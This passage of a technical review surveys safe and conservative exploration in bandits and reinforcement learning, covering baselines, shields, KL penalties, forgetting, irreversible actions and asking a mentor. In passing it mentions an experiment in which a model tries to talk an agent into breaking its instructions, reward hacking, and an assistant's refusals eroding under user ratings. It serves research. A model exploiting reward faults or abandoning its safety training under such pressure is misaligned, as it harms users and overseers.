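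The information a baseline provides can therefore matter more than the strictness of the constraint. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, describe a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues, who obtained a constant loss relative to the baseline even without complete feedback, provided that the baseline picks every action some of the time. Hu and colleagues weaken this condition for problems where each action combines several parts, as a route combines roads. The baseline then only has to use each road some of the time, even if it never takes the best route. Their algorithm's loss relative to the baseline grows with the logarithm of T, and its regret relative to the best route grows at about √T.

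Hu and colleagues prove that if the baseline leaves some parts unused, keeping the loss relative to it logarithmic can force regret of about T/log T over T rounds. For a million rounds, that is roughly 72,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The shop could meet Müller and colleagues' condition by defining its baseline as the old page plus a 1% share for each new design. The baseline would then include the losses from showing bad designs, but the company would have accepted those losses in advance.

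### Better bookkeeping reduces the cost

Much of Conservative UCB's extra regret comes from its caution in estimating the budget. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues simulated a version that could check the constraint exactly. It had almost the same regret as the unconstrained method, while the ordinary version had much more, so the constraint itself added little regret in that simulation.

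No real system can check the constraint exactly, but Garcelon and colleagues found two ways to get closer. The first is to add up the rewards actually received and allow one margin of error for the total, instead of valuing each action at the bottom of its estimated range. The second is for when the most promising action fails the check. The system then looks for another promising action that passes before it falls back on the baseline. They tested these changes on 70 simulated problems with ten actions, α = 0.05 and a million rounds. Even on the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, it cut regret by more than 51%. The first change alone cut it by 43%.

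They also let the system meet the constraint only at regular checkpoints, as if a manager reviewed the figures every few days. Once the checkpoints are far enough apart, the penalty disappears from the regret bound. The required spacing grows quickly as α shrinks.

Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the constraint to the reward actually received, with no allowance for bad luck. Their method can be added to any standard bandit algorithm. Before each trial, it checks whether the total reward would still be high enough if the trial yielded nothing. In the earlier example, the first trial still comes after nine baseline rounds. But if that trial yields 1, the system can run two more trials straight away without breaking the constraint, even if both yield nothing. Conservative UCB would go back to the baseline, because one trial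 gives very little evidence about an action's mean.

The penalty in Du and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on T, even logarithmically. This also holds for linear bandits, where the system can learn about one action from others. In their experiments, the constrained system fell behind the unconstrained one early on, and then the gap stayed constant.

The way a system tracks its budget has to suit the feedback it gets, though. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) study systems that show a user two options and learn only which one the user prefers, as developers do when they tune language models on human preferences. A comparison reveals the difference between two options but not how good either one is. They show that a standard budget test can therefore stay too pessimistic forever, so that regret grows in proportion to T. They instead score each option by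 its probability of beating the best one available, because that probability depends only on differences between options.

Falling back on the baseline also causes a problem here, because the system learns nothing from comparing the baseline with itself. Deb and colleagues' constraint counts only the better option in each pair, so their algorithm can safely learn about another option by pairing it with the baseline. With both changes, the penalty again has a limit that doesn't grow with T. Under this constraint, the system can still show the user one poor option in a pair.

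### When actions have consequences

In a bandit problem, using the baseline policy for a round always adds to the budget. It may not when earlier actions affect later rewards. For example, a delivery robot that has explored its way into a blocked street may earn very little even after it returns to its usual policy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to such problems. The algorithm builds a model of the environment from its data and uses pessimistic estimates from that model to check each new policy before trying it.

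If the robot starts each run from the same place, the number of runs in which it must use the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the total time, T. If it operates continuously, the bound on the number of baseline steps grows at about √T. That is not a fixed sum, but total regret still grows at the usual √T rate. This result also assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent.

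Garcelon and colleagues tested the continuous version on a simulation of ordering stock for a warehouse. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. In 100 simulations of 70,000 steps each, the conservative algorithm always met its constraint. The unconstrained algorithm learned faster but often broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps.

### When every run has to meet the minimum

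If a robot damages itself while learning to walk, high rewards from earlier runs don't undo the damage. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore require every run's expected reward to be no more than κ below the baseline's. The system can't use extra reward from earlier runs to offset a bad one, but it can mix the baseline policy with a new one within a single run.

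The StepMix algorithm follows the baseline for the first part of a run, then switches to a promising new policy. It finds the earliest switch for which a pessimistic estimate of performance still meets the minimum. It sometimes switches one step earlier to use up the remaining allowance. A robot with 20 steps per run might at first explore only in the last two or three. As its estimates improve, it can switch sooner, until it follows the new policy from the start.

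With S states, A actions, H steps per run and N runs, regret is at most about

√(H³·S·A·N) + H³·S·A·Δ₀/κ²

leaving out constants, logarithms and some smaller terms. Δ₀ is again the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Halving κ quadruples the second term but doesn't change the first, which is the usual regret. For two earlier algorithms that handle general cost limits, Li and colleagues list regret bounds with a factor of 1/κ in front of √N. Halving κ doubles those bounds for runs of any length.

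The difference lies mainly in what the constraint measures. In StepMix, the minimum applies to the same reward the system is trying to maximise. The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always meets the minimum, and the constraint stops mattering once the system's estimates are good enough. With a limit on close passes to pedestrians, the best delivery policy may lie exactly on the limit, where uncertain estimates keep reducing the reward. Conservative constraints therefore resemble the favourable case for Safe-LUCB, where the constraint had slack at the best action.

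The method also depends on averaging over the steps of a run. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires every round to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward. If the web shop's designs had nothing in common, this rule would permanently forbid trying any new design. A system can learn under it only if the baseline's results also provide information about other actions, much as with the therapist and the muscle stimulator.

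### Exploring safely before the goal is known

The results so far concern constraints on reward, but Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) reach a similar conclusion for a separate safety cost in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. In reward-free learning, a system first explores without a reward. Someone then specifies a goal, and the system must produce a near-best policy from the data it already has. A delivery robot might map a district this way before anybody decides which deliveries matter most.

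Huang and colleagues' method, SWEET, requires the expected cost of every exploratory run to stay within a limit b, on a scale where a run's total cost is between 0 and 1. The operator must supply a baseline policy whose expected cost is below b by a margin of at least κ. SWEET follows this policy until its model of the environment is accurate enough to confirm that the baseline is well within the limit. Then, among all policies whose estimated cost plus possible error is at most b, it follows the one with the greatest uncertainty. It repeats this step until the greatest uncertainty among these policies is small enough.

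The system can still learn about policies outside the safe set, because the limit applies to expected cost and so allows it to mix them with safe ones. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the baseline's cost is 0.1, and another policy, about which nothing is known, could have a cost as high as 1. The system can choose that policy at random 22% of the time and the baseline otherwise, because the expected cost is then at most 0.3. Huang and colleagues use this idea to prove that once SWEET's predictions are accurate for every policy in the safe set, they are also fairly accurate for the rest.

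To come within ε of the best policy, a reward-free system with no constraint needs about

H·S²·A/ε²

runs, again leaving out constants and logarithms. When the constraint applies only during exploration, SWEET needs about

(H·S²·A/ζ²)·(1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where ζ is again the safety margin of the policy with the most room. The baseline's own margin, κ, hardly matters when the target is precise. With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, the term in κ adds only 1%.

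The phrase "nearly no additional" in the title is accurate only if ζ is treated as a constant. In the example with a limit of 0.3, ζ is between 0.2 and 0.3, so the constraint multiplies the bound by 11 to 25. This factor doesn't depend on the target precision, but it isn't small, and it grows quickly as the safety margin shrinks. If the final policy has to meet a different cost limit, the bound rises further. In Huang and colleagues' version for very large state spaces, κ also matters more, because 1/κ² multiplies the whole bound.

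SWEET also permits some dangerous runs. In the example, the system picks the unknown policy in more than one run in five. Even if that policy caused the maximum harm every time, the average would still be within the limit. That may be acceptable in Huang and colleagues' example of mobile phone networks, where the harm is wasted electricity, but it is much harder to accept in their other example, self-driving cars.

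### What the argument assumes

All these results assume a baseline that is already acceptable. Its reward need not be known exactly, because Conservative UCB can learn it with little extra loss of reward. Li and colleagues show that a system can even derive the baseline from records of an older policy, provided that policy exceeded the minimum by some margin κ. The number of recorded runs needed grows in proportion to 1/κ² as the margin shrinks. A company replacing a system that has run for years may well have enough records, but one launching a new kind of product has none.

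The baseline also has to stay as good as it was. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) explicitly assumes limits on the baseline's shortfall that don't depend on how long the system runs. The guarantees for unchanging rewards assume that what the system learned early remains true, so the argument weakens if conditions keep changing or an early error is permanent.

A single trial must also have a known worst result. Nine baseline rounds were enough in the first example because no action could yield less than zero. If one trial could lose 100 units, the system would need 2,009 baseline rounds before it could risk one. If a trial's possible loss has no limit, no number of baseline rounds is enough.

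Finally, the budget treats losses and gains as interchangeable. A company that loses sales on Monday can make up for them with extra sales on Tuesday. But a patient who gets a worse treatment on Monday gains nothing when another patient gets a better one on Tuesday, even if the clinic's average never falls below the minimum.

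## The view that the right constraint speeds learning

A learning system spends many of its early trials on useless or destructive actions. If a restriction rules these out in advance, more trials go to actions worth comparing. Limiting how far each update can move the policy may also help, because it stops a run of unlucky trials from undoing what the system has already learned.

### Blocking fatal actions

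Suppose a delivery robot has to pass ten junctions to reach a customer. Each junction has four exits. Three lead to the next junction, some faster than others, and the fourth leads to a staircase, where the robot falls and the run ends. At first the robot picks exits at random, so it reaches the customer with probability

(3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 5.6%

or about once in 18 runs. If software removes the staircases from its options, it gets there every time. In 1,000 choices of exit, it then makes 100 deliveries instead of about 15. It also gets as much practice at the last junction as at the first, whereas without the block it reaches the last junction in only 7.5% of runs.

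The advantage is smaller for a fast learner. A robot that remembered every fall would fall at most ten times, once per junction, and after that the block would make no difference. The block prevents far more falls in a city with thousands of staircases, or if the robot needs many falls to learn to avoid each staircase.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call this kind of software a shield. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of what the environment can do. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the system can stay safe forever, even if the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to one of those states, so a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

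One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in per second. The shield stops the system from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could bring the water too close to the top. Within these limits, the system learns which water levels use the least energy.

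Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, it could lead to a violation. How much the shield hinders learning therefore depends on how accurate the model is. If the inflow never actually exceeded 1 litre per second, three seconds would add only 3 litres, and the shield would forbid safe openings between 93 and 96 litres until someone corrected the model.

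In their experiments, shielded systems learned faster in two grid worlds, a driving simulation and the water tank. In the video game Seaquest, the shield, which controlled when a submarine could surface, made no difference to the score. Some of the gain in the grid worlds may come from extra training data. When the shield replaced an action, the system updated its estimates for both the rejected action and the replacement, or for up to four actions if it had submitted a ranked list of three. In the larger grid, only a shielded system that used such a list, with no penalty for rejected actions, found the best path. Other shielded versions settled on worse paths.

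A shield can also allow a small amount of risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·q(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and q(s′) is the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from state s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen limit. In one test, a robot had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield it also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in. In a second test, the robot had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded robot learned the task quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture and its reward stayed low.

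These comparisons measure the value of the designer's knowledge as well as that of the block. The program built its model directly from the definition of the test environment, so the shield started with accurate information about dangers that the unshielded robot had to discover. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also works only for environments with fairly few states.

Operators choose shields for safety, so this is evidence that a safety rule can speed up learning. But in most of these tests the unsafe actions also ended the run or lost reward, so a good policy would have avoided them anyway. If the robot's fastest route ran through a crowd, a shield that protected pedestrians would shorten learning but leave the robot with a permanently slower route, just as the ban on the web shop's best page shortened the test but permanently lowered sales.

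### Limiting the size of each update

Suppose the web shop shows page A to 90% of visitors and page B to 10%. Of the visitors who see page A, 5% buy something, compared with 4% for page B. In a test with 100 visitors per page, page B will get more sales about three times in ten, by chance. If the software then switches everyone to page B, the shop loses 90 sales for every 10,000 visitors. If a rule prevents any page's share from changing by more than a fifth in one update, page B's share rises only to 12% and the shop loses 2 sales. Later tests will probably reverse the mistake.

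The same rule delays good changes. If page B were better, the shop would need nine updates to show it to half its visitors, even if every test gave the right answer.

A trust region is a limit of this kind on how far one update may move a policy. The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible actions or responses y. It is zero when the policies are identical and large when p often does something that q rarely does. A trust-region method looks for the update with the greatest estimated improvement among those that keep this distance below a set limit.

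A cheaper version builds the limit into the training objective. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, use it in a system that lets a language model learn from its interactions while in use. Training maximises

Σₜ min(ρₜ·Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ)

Here ρₜ is the new policy's probability of giving response t, divided by the probability under the policy that originally gave it. Aₜ is a noisy estimate of how much better than usual the response was. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Raising the probability of a good response improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1 + ε, so a lucky result can't push the policy much further. Lowering the probability of a bad response stops improving the objective once the ratio falls to 1 − ε.

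Fallah and colleagues tested the system on 100 scenarios in which another model tried to talk the agent into breaking its instructions and changed tactics as the agent improved. With the best of three training algorithms, the agent's success rate rose from 27% to 75%. The system stored each interaction and reused it for several updates. With one algorithm, performance improved as the researchers raised the limit on reuse from 1 update to 25, but training collapsed when the limit was 50. At that limit, much of the data came from versions of the policy very different from the current one.

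A stricter limit on the age of the data prevented that collapse, but clipping did not. Fallah and colleagues did not run the system without clipping, so their results don't show how much clipping helped. They chose both limits to keep training stable. The task involved safety, but neither limit stopped the agent from giving a harmful response while it learned.

### Penalising distance from a reference model

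A trust region measures distance from the latest policy, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. Developers of language models often add a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a given prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

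π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore makes good responses more likely in proportion to how often the reference model already gives them.

Suppose a question has one right answer, which earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. The table shows the probability that the best penalised policy picks the right answer.

| Penalty β | Reference model is right 1 time in 10 | Reference model is right 1 time in a million |
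|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A penalty of 0.1 barely limits improvement if the reference model already finds the answer sometimes, but it rules out nearly all possible improvement if the answer is very rare.

Recent theorems seem to show that such a penalty greatly speeds up learning. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm for penalised bandit problems whose regret, leaving out constants, is at most

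η·d·ln(N·T/δ)

Here η is 1/β, N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how hard they are to tell apart, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. If d stays roughly constant, regret grows as log T instead of the usual √T.

The penalty helps because it makes the best policy change smoothly as the estimated rewards change. After t rounds, those estimates are typically off by about 1/√t. Without a penalty, an error that small can make the system pick the wrong action, which may lose about 1/√t in that round. The penalty limits the effect of the error to a slight shift in the action probabilities. Near the top of a smooth curve, a small shift loses an amount proportional to the square of the error, or about η/t. Over a million rounds, 1/√t adds up to about 2,000 and 1/t to about 14.

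But regret here is measured against the best penalised policy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), which covers systems whose candidate reward functions are all slightly wrong, uses the same comparison. In the table, a system with β = 0.5 and a reference model that is right one time in ten could have no regret by this measure and still answer correctly only 45% of the time. It would give about 550,000 wrong answers over a million questions, and its regret by the ordinary definition would grow in proportion to T.

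To approach the truly best policy, the operator has to weaken the penalty as the run gets longer. Let p be the probability that the reference policy picks the best action. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) assumes, for a similar problem, that the reference gives every action some chance, so p is above zero. The penalty then costs at most ln(1/p)/η per round, and the total loss compared with the truly best policy is at most about

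η·d·ln(N·T/δ) + T·ln(1/p)/η

A larger η increases the first term and reduces the second. With the best choice of η, the total again grows roughly as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. These theorems therefore show that a system can quickly find the best policy near its reference, but not that a penalty helps it find the best policy overall sooner.

### Staying close to the old model preserves old skills

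A restriction that slows learning on a new task could still leave the model better overall if it reduces forgetting of earlier skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training a model on a new task: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Both methods improved the new skill on maths, science and tool-use tasks, but supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting.

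They traced the difference to how far each method moved the model from its original policy. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, an answer counted as correct if it was odd or even to match the digit shown. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the model outputs "4" 60% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit 30% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the model outputs "4" 86% of the time and "2" 14%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If the training examples instead label every even digit "2", the model learns to always output "2", which is also correct, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

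Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that reinforcement learning ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting one. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. Fine-tuning on the example answers that required the smallest change caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

How an operator measures distance also matters. In the digit experiment, changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, so a rule that limits how far the weights move could block harmless updates and allow some that erase old skills.

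None of this establishes that a penalty is necessary, because Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had none. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on others. The results for the largest Llama model, in percentage points, were:

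| Task trained on | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues then compared reinforcement learning with a penalty of β = 0.05 and with none. The balance between gains and losses was similar, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Learning from the model's own current answers mattered most. Fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they had the model generate new example answers at the start of each pass through the data. They found that KL divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues' rule may not always hold.

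### Fast-Slow Training and the ability to keep learning

Long training can also make a model worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by storing part of what a model learns in its written instructions. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between editing the instructions and updating the model's weights. Every six training steps, a second model reads examples of failed attempts and proposes edits to the instructions, and the best four or eight versions are kept. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights while the model works under each version in turn.

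They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. The ceilings in the table are the accuracies each method would eventually reach, according to curves fitted to the results.

| Task | Speed-up in training steps | Reduction in attempts needed | Ceiling, ordinary method | Ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 3.0 times | 51% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
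| Maths | 1.4 times | 16% | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 3.0 times | 51% | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Working on the instructions makes each step slower. On the program task, each step takes about twice as long, but the method still reaches the ordinary method's best score in about a third less time.

For the same score, Fast-Slow Training kept the weights closer to the original model, with up to 70% less KL divergence. The models also learned later tasks better. After ordinary training on maths, a model moved to the claim-checking task fell to nearly 0% accuracy and stayed there. After Fast-Slow Training on maths, a model learned claim-checking almost as well as one with no earlier training. When the first task was physics instead, the final scores were closer, at 19.9% and 24.2%.

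It is tempting to conclude that less drift preserved the ability to learn, but on maths, where the difference in later learning was greatest, the two methods had drifted about equally for a given score. Tiwari and colleagues also trained models on claim-checking, program outputs and physics in turn, without restarting. Ordinary training stalled on the second task, so they tried several remedies:

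| Method | Final accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With some data from earlier tasks mixed in | 19.1% |
| With a penalty for distance from the original model | 20.2% |
| With instructions improved once at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

The penalty did not help at the only strength tested (β = 0.001). Every method kept 44% to 46% accuracy on the first task, so forgetting doesn't explain the differences either. Most of the gain came from improving the instructions. Fast-Slow Training is therefore weak evidence for constraints, because it gives the system a second place to store what it learns and doesn't prevent the weights from changing.

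A model's behaviour can also change a lot when its weights change only a little. On the program task, one model trained this way scored 43.1% with its evolved instructions and 25.1% without them. An operator who compared only its weights with those of the tested version would miss much of what had changed.

Another possibility is to limit how suddenly the task changes. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly, for example by giving every image a new random label. When they blended each task into the next, in some cases by slowly raising the share of new data, networks kept their ability to learn for longer. Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only a little, so training can follow them instead of getting stuck at a poor solution. An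 operator could use the same method when a product's purpose changes. The result suggests that abrupt tests exaggerate how much plasticity a system would lose in ordinary use.

### When to drop or reset the penalty

Some recent training recipes, including the main runs by Tiwari and colleagues, leave out the penalty. A developer might do this because, as the table of right answers shows, the penalty can prevent most of the possible gain on a reasoning problem that the reference model almost never solves. With β = 0.1, a right answer whose probability starts at one in a million can rise only to 2.2%.

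As a compromise, the developer can reset the reference, making the improved policy the new reference and training again with the same penalty. This can raise the probability of the right answer from 2.2% to 99.8%. But the penalty then limits only how far the model can move between resets, so after enough resets the model can end up any distance from the original.

The case for a penalty is strongest when the reference model already gives good answers fairly often and the reward is unreliable. A model may then learn to exploit faults in the reward, which developers call reward hacking, and staying close to the reference limits the damage. When a program can check every answer and good ones are rare, the penalty prevents less damage and holds back more learning. Results can also depend on what researchers measure. A developer who looks only at the new task may conclude that the penalty does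 harm, while one who also tests old skills may find that its benefits outweigh the harm. Chen and colleagues measured both and usually found little difference, though they tested only one penalty strength.

Most of these limits on updates are meant to keep training stable or preserve skills, so their benefits don't prove that a safety constraint would also help. Preserving skills and keeping a model safe overlap when safety is one of the old skills. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests in their measure of forgetting, but the average drop doesn't show how much of the loss was in safety. In their experiments, however, the reward for the new task did not depend on whether the model stayed safe.

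A system that learns from its users may be rewarded for behavior that its safety training discouraged, as the coding assistant described earlier is. Learning from its own answers wouldn't protect the assistant's refusals, because users would give the best ratings to answers in which it complied. A penalty for distance from the tested model would slow the loss of refusals, but could also slow improvement on ordinary coding requests. A rule that applied only to risky requests would interfere less with useful learning, if the operator could reliably identify those requests.

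## When errors are permanent or conditions keep changing

The theorems showing that a constraint causes only a limited total loss assume that a bad trial does no lasting damage and that what the system learns stays true. A system that can ruin itself with one action may never recover what it loses by exploring. A system in changing conditions has to explore again after each change, so the constraint may cause a new loss each time.

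### An untried action that may be ruinous

Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.5 per round in its usual district and has never gone through a certain one-way gate. The gate leads either to a better district, where the robot would earn 1 per round from then on, or to a pit, where it would never earn anything again. The robot can't tell which from outside. If it goes through after t rounds out of T, its regret is

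better district: 0.5·t
pit: 0.5·(T − t)

The average regrets in the two cases always add up to 0.5T. So whatever rule the robot follows, even a random one, its average regret is at least 0.25T in at least one case. Over 1,000 rounds, a robot that goes through at once loses 500 if it finds the pit, and a robot that never goes through loses 500 if the better district was there. Tossing a coin at the start makes the average loss 250 in both cases. A longer run doesn't help, because the losses grow in proportion to T. If the robot could climb out of the pit, it could find out which case it was in with a single trial, losing only about 0.5.

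*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar problem, with two untried actions, "Heaven or Hell". Such problems weaken the complaint that constraints withhold information. A rule that keeps the gate shut does withhold information, but a robot without the rule can get that information only by risking a catastrophe it can't undo.

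Knowing something about similar situations can help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a system that decides in each round whether to act or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The system starts with the information that acting earns a positive reward in one familiar situation and that rewards change by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

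This knowledge is useless if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1 and the system faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. Acting is equally likely to earn 1 every time or to lose 999. A system that acts even once has an average regret of about 500, and so does one that never acts. Liaw and Plaut use this argument to prove that no algorithm can keep regret low in both cases.

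They also show that caution works when situations are all drawn from the same distribution. Their algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and it stops acting where the evidence shows harm. Its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, though the guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of measurements describing a situation grows. In the same setting, an algorithm that always acts in the first round, as standard bandit methods do, can have infinite expected regret.

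### Exploring only where the system can return

A novice flying a model helicopter stays low enough at first to land safely by switching off the motor. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this habit into a constraint. Most exploration methods assume that a system can get from any state to any other, which theorists call ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel instead require the system to keep open a way back to its home state:

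P(the system can get home if recalled at time T) ≥ δ

The operator chooses δ, for instance 95%. The probability covers both chance events and the system's uncertainty about its environment.

A single return plan has to work despite that uncertainty. Suppose a courtyard has two doors, and a robot knows that one leads home and the other locks behind it, but not which is which. A way home exists, but any plan has only a 50% chance of finding it, so a robot with δ = 95% must stay out of the courtyard. A list of safe streets wouldn't be enough either, because risk can build up with repeated use. If the robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a road, it has only a 37% chance of making 100 crossings without getting stuck.

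Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets this constraint is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The system still meets the original constraint, but it may pass up some safe exploration.

Even so, the method explored better than standard ones in their experiments, including a simulation of exploring Martian terrain. A rover that gets stuck learns nothing more, so a constraint that keeps it moving can increase what it learns. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a similar test on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain. A rover that didn't check for a way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only for a way back, not for dangerous slopes, treated every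 location as reachable. With both checks, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

The return requirement doesn't solve the problem of the gate. It forbids the robot to go through even if the better district is on the other side, because the robot couldn't come back. The rule therefore blocks permanent improvements along with permanent harm. It also works only if the system can predict something about a place before visiting it, as the rover could by assuming that neighbouring ground has a similar height.

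### Why exploring everything ends in disaster

A system that must eventually find the best policy in every possible environment can never stop testing dangerous actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that

V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0

as time goes on. The first term is the best expected future reward from the agent's current position, and the second is what the agent can expect from its own policy π. This is a modest standard in one way, because an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no policy could do any better from there. But the agent has to meet it in every environment that a computer program could describe.

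Suppose the agent jumps off a ledge ten times, survives, and never jumps again. Some program describes an environment that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which the eleventh jump brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that stops jumping would fail to become optimal in that environment. It can't tell the two environments apart, so it has to keep jumping. If each jump destroys it with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving n jumps is at most

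(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 37% after 1,000 jumps and 0.005% after 10,000. The agent avoids destruction only if it becomes unable to cause it, for instance because it can no longer reach the ledge. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. Their proof assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, but they note that the conclusion holds without this assumption for all known asymptotically optimal agents.

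The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and an agent can avoid it by accepting a lower standard. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between an action that always earns 0.5 and one that earns nothing at first but might start to earn 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never earn anything, so it is worth trying early on. If the action has still earned nothing by step 100, the agent puts the chance that it ever will at about 1%, and further trials would lose more reward than they are likely to gain. If the agent then stops trying it, it may miss a better action forever. Where mistakes are permanent, that can be a reasonable tradeoff, since an operator who limits exploration gives up a guarantee that was unsafe to pursue.

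### Asking for help

Someone who already knows what lies behind the gate could answer the robot's question without a trial. Cohen and colleagues design an agent, Mentee, that explores only by asking a mentor to choose its actions. It is more likely to ask when it expects to learn more from the answer. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of asking shrinks to zero.

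Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. A trapped agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked the mentor for help on 6.7% of steps. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, which it makes as safe as the mentor's behavior. Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own wrong prediction.

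The amount of help a system needs depends on how far each answer generalises. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts with a negative result. It divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. A system that rarely asks its mentor for help has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over a long run these risks add up to near-certain disaster, even though the mentor could have avoided it.

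They restore a guarantee with two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The mentor's answers must also carry over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation:

|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Here μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding disaster after taking action a in situation s. The inequality means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds only a little risk.

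The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to systems whose actions affect what happens later. Their algorithm queries the mentor at random a small share of the time to learn the mentor's policy, which keeps mistakes rare. It also queries the mentor before taking any action the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation, so that the mistakes it does make are small.

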